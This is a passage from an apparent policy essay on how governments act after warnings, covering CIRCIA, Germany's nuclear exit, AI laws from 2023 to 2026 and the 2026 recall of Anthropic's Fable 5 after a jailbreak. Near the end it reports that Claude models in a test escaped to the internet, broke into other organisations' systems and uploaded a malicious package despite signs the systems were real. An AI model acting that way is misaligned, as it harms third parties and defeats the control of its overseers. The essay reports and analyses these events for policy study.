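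Some of this delay was planned, as Congress had given CISA about three and a half years to write the rule. The task was also large. One security executive interviewed by Poireault estimates that the draft covers 316,000 organisations. About 72,000 of them are defence contractors that already report incidents to the Defense Department, and other companies have duties under their own industries' rules. Many commenters on the draft asked for a narrower scope, a lighter burden and a better fit with these existing rules. In September 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that officials had given the fit with existing rules a lot of attention, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

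Consultation may well improve the rule by reducing duplicate reports, which take up staff time during an attack. It also gives affected companies repeated chances to weaken the law. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* presents even the White House review as an opening for last-minute engagement. A shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security added to the delay. The legal deadline put little pressure on CISA, because missing it did not bring the duties into force or put a simpler rule in place.

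### Power, organisation and unfinished rules

Control of the legislature mattered most in the gun cases, where the parties wanted opposite laws. In Germany, the same government extended the operating lives of nuclear plants and then reversed the extension after Fukushima, so a change of party can't explain the reversal. The risk of losing elections probably contributed to it. Baden-Württemberg, a rich state that Merkel's party had governed for 58 years, voted sixteen days after the accident, and the Greens won the state premiership for the first time.

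Coffee's argument that a disaster can briefly overcome an organised industry fits the German case, since the power companies lost the extra years they had just gained. It fits the gun cases poorly, because school shootings also prompted the organised opponents of regulation to spend more. Supporters of the German exit had been organising since the 1970s, and had a party in parliament and an earlier law to restore. Far more Americans support background checks than oppose them, but a large majority in a poll does not give a legislator the same reason to fear losing a seat as an organised group does. The strength of the groups demanding a measure before the shock may therefore matter as much as the strength of the industry resisting it.

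Congress had already agreed on CIRCIA, the cyber law, and the remaining disputes moved to the agency. The German act closed eight reactors on the day it came into force because it left no comparable definitions for an agency to write. That speed left little chance to correct a mistake before the act took effect. CIRCIA allowed years for correction, but the reporting gap stayed open in the meantime. Any estimate of how long a postponed AI law would take to work after a warning should therefore include the time an agency needs to write the rules.

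## The AI policy window after ChatGPT, 2023 to early 2026

A successful product pushed AI safety up the political agenda, whereas the crises described so far began with an attack, a crash, a disease or an accident. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it reached about 100 million users within two months. During 2023 governments issued orders, signed declarations and founded institutes to address dangers that mostly had not yet materialised. Some of that work collapsed from late 2024 onward, but California and New York enacted AI safety laws in 2025 without a disaster to prompt them.

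### Washington's priorities before ChatGPT

In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) examined 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the US government listed as central to its AI strategy, and labelled each relevant paragraph by the problems, solutions and events it mentioned. Innovation was the leading theme in 40 of the documents and ethics in only 12, although the two came up almost equally often, in 59 and 57 documents respectively.

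Nearly 96% of the events officials cited were developments such as technical advances, military competition or adoption by industry. Scandals, accidents and protests made up the rest, even though the press had covered biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests and self-driving car crashes. Officials hardly ever cited warnings from famous figures such as Stephen Hawking.

The proposed solutions had the same slant. More than half were calls for cooperation, research, better access to data or a larger technical workforce. Schiff suggests that officials found some ethical proposals too radical and others not technically ready. In 2019, for instance, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported broad agreement that ethics should shape AI standards, but doubted that the science was good enough to write them.

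One person did all the labelling. Most of the documents came from executive agencies, so the study shows little about Congress. It does suggest that the executive branch entered the 2020s with many principles for AI but few worked-out rules.

### How the window opened

On March 22, 2023, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. On May 16, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed it.

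On July 21, 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including a promise to test models for dangerous capabilities before release. On October 30, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which directed agencies to write safety standards and required developers of the most powerful models to report their test results. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva et al., 2025) cites a poll in which 78% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported the order. Congress had passed no AI safety law that Biden could use, so he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute for directing industry in the national interest. Critics called this use of the act an overreach.

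Two days later Britain opened an international summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause serious harm. Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. The American institute was part of NIST and had no regulatory powers.

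The EU went further because it already had a bill. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring. Member states were drafting text on general-purpose systems before ChatGPT appeared, and in June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the developers of large models. France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these duties with codes of conduct that November, but the negotiators kept binding rules. The Parliament approved the final text on March 13, 2024, by 523 votes to 46.

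### How it partly closed

Members of the 2023–24 Congress introduced many AI bills, of which Carvão and colleagues analysed 150, and Senate leaders took advice in closed forums in the autumn of 2023. None of this produced a law imposing safety duties on developers of advanced AI. The full Senate never voted even on a modest bill to give the American safety institute a basis in law, which a Senate committee had approved in July 2024. In September 2026, News From The States (*‘Dumbfounds us all’*, 2026) still expected Congress to pass nothing on AI before the elections except, possibly, a weak measure on electricity costs.

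California's legislature came closer with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. The state could have sued developers over catastrophic harm. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate followed 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, arguing that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller ones could be equally dangerous.

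Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. At the AI summit in Paris the next month, the hosts emphasised investment, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. Britain then renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The next dispute was over pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law. On May 22, 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove that provision. In a December executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds.

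In June 2026, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly passing AI laws despite Trump's order. That month, a Republican and a Democrat in the House circulated a draft bill to pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The dispute continued at the end of November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) described EPIC's opposition to each federal attempt to override state laws.

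The EU delayed parts of its AI Act. The strictest rules for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but they depended on technical standards that did not exist. The Commission had requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved most of the high-risk rules to December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Member states gave the law final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) complains that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only bought the EU time.

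### What lasted, and what came later

The delays affected the older part of the AI Act. The chapter on general-purpose models, which ChatGPT made important, took effect on schedule in August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. To help developers comply, the Commission published a code of practice in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The code is still the main practical guide, but a company that follows it is not legally presumed to comply with the Act. Only formal standards can create that presumption, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for these models.

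In California, Newsom had asked three academics for advice in the same month as the veto. Their working group published its report in June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that good evidence includes modelling and historical comparison as well as observed harm, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would be destructive. It recommends transparency, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and an incident reporting system, partly because these would give later legislators better evidence.

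Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. They do not have to hire auditors or build a shutdown mechanism into their models.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026)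 points out that the public has no right to see these reports.

The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, more than eighteen months after the legislature passed it. The state office responsible for it made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Registration for developers opened on November 10, and a week later the attorney general announced an enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has enacted a similar law that will take effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

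SB 53 is a rare example of a legislature adopting a postponed safety measure after a period of study instead of a crisis. The delay gave California better evidence and a law that companies found easier to accept, but that law omits the parts of SB 1047 that would have restricted developers most. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, which also published Rinehart's case for waiting, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. On that view, leaving out the stricter duties was sensible. However, California has yet to show that it could adopt them later.

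### Were the ambitions too large?

Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, wrote two months after the veto that the policy window had been too small for what safety advocates wanted to pass. They wanted rules for capabilities that did not yet exist, so they had to describe alarming futures to win support. Some officials came away with an exaggerated sense of how soon AI would help people make pathogens, and the advocates lost credibility when early tests found little such risk. The rules would also have imposed costs immediately, while nobody would have seen the disasters they prevented.

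Leicht adds that alliances made matters worse. In California, groups with other reasons to slow AI, such as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, endorsed SB 1047, while many opponents kept fighting the bill after Wiener made concessions. Those opponents now knew one another and would be stronger next time. Leicht would have concentrated on building and protecting the safety institutes, whose expertise would influence policy when the next window opened. But he concedes that this advice is less persuasive if AI's dangers arrive suddenly, without an earlier warning.

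The contrast between SB 1047 and SB 53 supports him. The same senator wrote both bills, and Newsom vetoed the first but signed the second, less demanding one a year later. SB 53 also applies only to developers of very large models, so Newsom's stated objection to singling them out can't fully explain the veto. But other things had changed by then, including the evidence, and the revocation of Biden's order had given states more reason to act.

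Federal events fit Leicht's account less well. The bill to put the safety institute into law was very modest but still failed. The institute was also less secure than Leicht hoped, although he had warned that its link to Biden's order made it vulnerable. Carvão and colleagues interviewed a member of a developer's safety team who valued the institute's help with tests that a company might not legally be able to run alone. Several congressional staff wanted the institute to have more money or a firmer legal basis, while others doubted the quality of its work or opposed giving it a larger role.

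His pathogen example also looks different now. Six months after his essay, the California study cited a test on which OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and a warning from OpenAI that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The advocates had been early rather than wrong. In 2023 the White House was willing to act, but the evidence was thin. By mid-2025 the evidence was much stronger, but the administration that wanted to use it had left office. The option models assume that a decision maker who learns more can still act on it, which was no longer true at the federal level.

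### Preparation, industry and elections

Schiff's findings suggest another explanation, that the United States had no proposal ready. The comparison with Europe supports this, since the European Parliament could add a chapter to an existing bill within months of ChatGPT's release. Europe had a similar problem later, when its finished law needed technical standards that were not ready. But a ready proposal was not enough in California, where SB 1047 was a complete bill that passed both chambers and the governor vetoed it.

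Companies that had asked for regulation in 2023 were less welcoming of a specific bill, SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In Carvão and colleagues' interviews, an industry executive recalled that about two years earlier, senators had wanted to regulate the underlying algorithms. The executive's company met resistance when it argued for regulating uses instead. The executive attributed that resistance to "the fear and the hype", which had since calmed down. This matches Downs's cycle, in which alarm gives way to worries about cost. But industry lobbying did not prevail everywhere, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 against pre-emption.

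The change of president explains why Biden's order ended, and much of what happened in Paris. It can't explain a Democratic governor's veto in September 2024 or Congress's failure to legislate before then. Nor does a change of party always undo AI safety policy. Leicht notes that Britain's Labour government, elected in 2024, seemed to be keeping most of the Conservatives' commitments on AI safety. Trump could end the American policy in a day because it was an executive order. To repeal a statute, he would have needed to win votes in Congress, as opponents of delayed-notice searches did after 2001.

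### Did it matter that nobody had been hurt?

Congress did pass one AI-related law in this period. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, bans the publication of sexual images of people without their consent, including ones made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them. It passed the House 409 to 2. The victims were real people who could testify, and few politicians wanted to defend the images. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that nearly all states have similar laws on AI-generated images, and that state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150.

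Laws passed quickly in response to a visible problem can fail in court. According to the same survey of state laws, more than half of the states restricted deceptive AI-generated material in election campaigns, but federal courts blocked California's and Hawaii's laws because their broad wording threatened parody and satire.

Visible harm is not enough by itself. Wrongful arrests and car crashes happened before 2021 but were hardly mentioned in the documents that Schiff read. Nor is it always necessary, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act passed without a catastrophe. The cases suggest that legislators who had seen no disaster would pass measures that cost companies little, but that stricter measures needed something more. This is partly good policy, because cheap measures were the ones worth adopting without waiting for a warning in the earlier worked example. It is less reassuring for anyone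 who counts on adopting expensive measures later.

### A product launch compared with a disaster

Like a disaster, ChatGPT made an abstract subject visible almost overnight, and officials responded with whatever legal powers they already had, as British ministers did with the 1984 public health law. But the response was far slower. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act within weeks of the September 11 attacks, while Biden's order came eleven months after ChatGPT and California's SB 53 almost three years after it. California used the time to discard an unpopular design and commission a study, which the House had no time to do on the morning it replaced its own surveillance bill.

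In Coffee's theory, reform relies on public anger that briefly weakens the companies responsible for a crash. The launch of ChatGPT instead strengthened AI developers by bringing them customers, investors and an argument that regulation would let China take the lead. Public opinion was also mixed. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, cited by Bommasani and colleagues, 48% said they were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% said they were optimistic or excited.

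Unlike a disaster, however, chatbots did not recede into the past. People kept using them, and developers kept releasing stronger models. Each release gave legislators a new reason to return to the subject, so attention lasted longer than Downs's cycle would suggest, at least in the states. In November 2026, before the RAISE Act had taken effect, its supporters were promoting a second version. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the new version would require independent audits, give regulators more power to examine how companies develop models, and possibly limit the computing resources those companies can use.

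## The United States government's response to Claude Mythos in 2026

The federal government moved much faster in June 2026 than California had with its safety law. It made an AI developer withdraw two models about a day after officials heard of a flaw in one of them. Congress had passed no law for such a case, so the Commerce Department used its export control powers. The public had access again by July 1. The speed of the response is some evidence that existing powers may be enough after a warning, but the details are less encouraging.

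### A dangerous model and a voluntary order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software, even in code that experts had studied for decades, and combine several of them into a working attack. The company thought the model was too dangerous for general release. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Anthropic first gave Mythos to twelve American technology and financial firms, in a programme called Glasswing, and then to about forty more software companies. These firms were supposed to fix their own products before attackers had similar tools.

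Officials disagreed about what to do next. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, wanted developers to prove their models were safe before releasing them, as drug makers must. Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute replied in the Washington Examiner that officials were overreacting (*If the administration panics at every AI advance*, 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, already had voluntary testing agreements with most leading developers.

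The White House invited AI executives to the signing of an executive order in late May, then abruptly postponed the signing, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners received it, while some in the industry wanted 14 days. President Trump signed a version with a 30-day period on June 2, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

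Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then offer the government early access to these models and may help choose the first outside users. Agencies had 60 days to design the process. One clause specifies that this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme would have gaps if major developers stayed out or the review period was too short to find the risks.

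### Nineteen days without the models

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release (Freifeld). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a similar source said only that Anthropic had given notice several times and officials had not objected.

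Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had labelled it a "supply chain risk". Officials later approved a list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, and Anthropic then told them it had added about fifty more. One of these was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

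On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 to get past its safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. According to an Anthropic source, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down at 1 p.m. on June 12. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

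The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had given no details and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The accounts are partly compatible, since Anthropic could have declined to withdraw the model without refusing to fix it.

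Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. CAISI and the NSA rejected the first changes as inadequate, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the list at any time. He withdrew all the controls on June 30, as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

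### How a letter took effect within hours

Export controls are meant to keep goods, software and know-how with military uses away from hostile governments. A company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, to send a controlled item abroad. The bureau usually lists controlled items in public regulations. It can also send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, often before issuing wider public rules.

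A letter of this kind requires no vote, public comment or court order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that it did not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments either (S&P Global, 2026). The letter to Anthropic carried criminal and civil penalties. It would stay in force until the bureau revised or withdrew it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

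American rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The letter therefore applied to foreign users everywhere, including some of Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

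### A rule about foreigners used as a recall

The licence requirement matched the risk poorly. Officials were worried about a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards that an American criminal could use as easily as a foreign one, yet the requirement applied only to foreigners. It worked as a general recall only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones. A developer that checked its customers' nationality could have kept selling to Americans. Firms that were using Mythos 5 to repair their software also lost access because of the letter, and they waited two weeks or more to get it back.

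The legal basis was uncertain too. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for fearing this, but it knows of no earlier case in which the second power supported a licence requirement for all foreigners worldwide.

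A second problem was whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau advised companies that remote use of software generally does not. A bill pending in Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the bureau lacks that power now. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user sees only the model's answers and never its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

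The Commerce Department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the export rules' provision on foreigners inside the country exempts the machine-readable form of ordinary programs, even though an engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct the original code from it. According to the Harvard Law Review, there is no reason to treat AI models more strictly.

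The other emergency powers it considers are weaker still. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions, reaches many foreign transactions, and sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the act bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a chatbot's answers. A 2019 executive order on foreign threats to information technology was designed for imports.

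The government got what it wanted anyway. Anthropic complied at once, and the controls ended a week after an Anthropic customer sued to overturn them. A company that loses money every day its best products are offline would rather negotiate than wait for a judge, so even a legally doubtful power can work for a few weeks.

### What the evidence showed

Officials described their evidence only in general terms. Kessler testified that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". He pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. Officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak had given access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

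Anthropic gives a much narrower account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the tasks with other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

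The company had a large financial interest in this conclusion, but some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her and thought the government's response to it was disproportionate. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

That is good evidence that the particular results were harmless, but weaker evidence that the risk was small, because a bypass matters more when the model behind the safeguards is more capable. An administration official told Axios that only Mythos had reached the level that worried them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it expected somebody to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, though testers had spent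 thousands of hours without finding one. A bypass discovered within days of release was a good reason to test the safeguards again, but withdrawing both models that same night required stronger evidence than officials have described.

The negotiations led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the recall improved safety only modestly.

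### From a voluntary order to de facto licensing

On June 26 OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system. He says the administration now decides what standards the most powerful models must meet, who receives them early and when the public may use them. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with a very different outlook, also concluded in June that the voluntary order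 had in practice set up compulsory approval.

When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler testified that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's process. An official had already told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. The order's clause against licensing remained in place, but a developer that relied on it would have been taking a serious commercial risk.

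*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and decided to keep it secret. It was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for Lawfare, points out that outsiders did not know which models the framework covers, who may see it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on such sharing could affect safety directly, since Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Developers under the secret framework also have no public rule to cite if officials refuse or delay. A licensing statute could require published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal.

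### Prudent or arbitrary?

The best defence of the recall is that officials knew very little, and wrongly restricting access was easier to undo than wrongly allowing it. Anthropic could restore access whenever the government was satisfied, whereas attacks on banks or power grids could have done lasting damage. Lutnick relaxed the controls in stages as the safeguards improved. The America First Policy Institute, which is sympathetic to the administration, credits the controls with keeping the models from adversaries such as China, but Anthropic says it was already blocking those countries.

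The government also gained some lasting cooperation. Anthropic promised expanded early access to its models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. Even Conner, in an article for the Center for American Progress, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Critics think the action was arbitrary. One critic, in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, calls it the worst version of licensing and suspects that the feud with Anthropic mattered more than the jailbreak. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard, and whether it had followed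 the consultation and public notice procedure that the law sets out for controls on emerging technologies.

The limits on GPT-5.6 weaken the theory that officials only wanted to punish Anthropic, since OpenAI was on better terms with the White House. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received a 90-minute ultimatum. Mutual distrust probably explains some of that difference, and a safety rule should not depend on whether the government and a company trust each other.

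No rule required the quick reversal, which also makes it less reassuring than it looks. Anthropic could send senior engineers to Washington within two days and keep them there, but a small company might not be able to. Under a seven-day limit like the one in Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, Lutnick would have had to defend the recall to Congress by June 19.

### Why biology and open models would be harder

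Anton Leicht and Alasdair Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expect improvised responses to work less well next time (*The Next Mythos Moments*, 2026). They think Mythos was an easy case in some ways. Firms such as Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had private access and could repair their own code, so a few weeks' warning may have been enough.

A model that helped people make biological weapons would need a different response. Vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment, systems for detecting new pathogens and checks on orders for synthetic DNA all take a long time to build. Officials could keep the model from the public during that work, but they would have to do so for months or years instead of weeks, under much greater pressure from its developer and competitors. The order's 30-day review would help little unless preparation had already started.

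Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder to control. The dispute over Fable 5 ended when Anthropic improved the safeguards on its own servers. Users of an open model can remove its safeguards, and once they have copies, the government cannot recall them by sending the developer a letter. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can then work only at particular chokepoints. The government may struggle to act even before publication, because Supreme Court rulings have left it few ways to regulate such models, according to Thorlin's *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026). The US government could also do little by letter about weights that a Chinese company had published.

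Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that the government may either overreact or find that it is too late to act. For example, officials who have no tests ready for open models may ban them all because the security agencies can offer no better option. The government may also be unable to fix a shortage of advanced chips if it discovers the problem after companies have sold them abroad.

The recall may also discourage companies from warning the government about dangers. Officials learned of the jailbreak because Amazon told them. A developer that found dangerous biological knowledge in its own model might now hesitate to report it if no law required a report and the likely result was a ban. Anthropic's new promises to share information are evidence against this prediction, but they cover only one company.

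Leicht and Phillips-Robins want CAISI to hire more staff and develop tests for open models now. They would start with voluntary reviews because Congress seemed unlikely to pass a major AI law in 2026. Both cautious and hopeful people can support this advice, since officials could also use better tests to tell when a model does not need restricting.

### The limits of acting without Congress

The executive branch can stop an American company from offering a closed model to the public within hours, and can use the threat of doing so to obtain early access and better safeguards. It has much less power over how a developer uses a model internally, where Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect some of the most serious future risks. A letter to one company also gives officials no new money. The Congressional Research Service found that the June order relied on existing funds, and that the Treasury had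 not specifically requested money for the new centre meant to coordinate software repairs.

Acting this way also harmed people who had nothing to do with the jailbreak. Customers lost tools they were using, and allied governments learned that Washington could cut off access without notice. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading of the letter, many companies selling AI over the internet might need licences for foreign customers and staff. This uncertainty could deter companies from offering useful products for much longer than nineteen days.

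The administration met two of the four conditions for acting well after a warning, since it clearly had the will to act and the letter took effect in time. The letter's authority was doubtful and its design was crude, both because it relied on a law written for another purpose. Anthropic and Conner each want a statute that would let the government block a dangerous model under stated rules. Conner's version would make the power temporary and subject to disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. Congress had enacted no such statute when a new alarm about AI began in September.

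## Congress and the AI alarm of September 2026

The alarm of September 2026 was a more direct test of Congress than the dispute over Mythos, because dozens of members now asked for a law. They had several bills to choose from, and some of the largest AI companies wanted Congress to regulate them. Yet by September 16, eight days after the warning that set off the alarm, reporters were writing that Congress had missed its chance to act before the November midterm elections.

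### Break-ins during tests, then a resignation

AI developers measure a model's hacking ability by having it attack practice targets. In July 2026 an OpenAI test led to a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Meta disclosed its own testing incident in August. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

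Anthropic wrote in its September assessment of these cases that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide their actions, but still judged their behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers intended, because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real. The four break-ins therefore happened both because of a human error in setting up the test and because the models continued despite this evidence.

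On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown that month. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) also names Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI among the leaders who wanted more government oversight.

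Most of the break-ins were already public, but Coxon's resignation largely prompted the main Senate negotiations, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. This fits Kingdon's view that an event holds attention better when it reinforces an existing worry. The resignation also made the alarm easier to dismiss. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility. Neither objection concerns the break-ins, which the companies themselves had disclosed.

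### Three weeks in Congress

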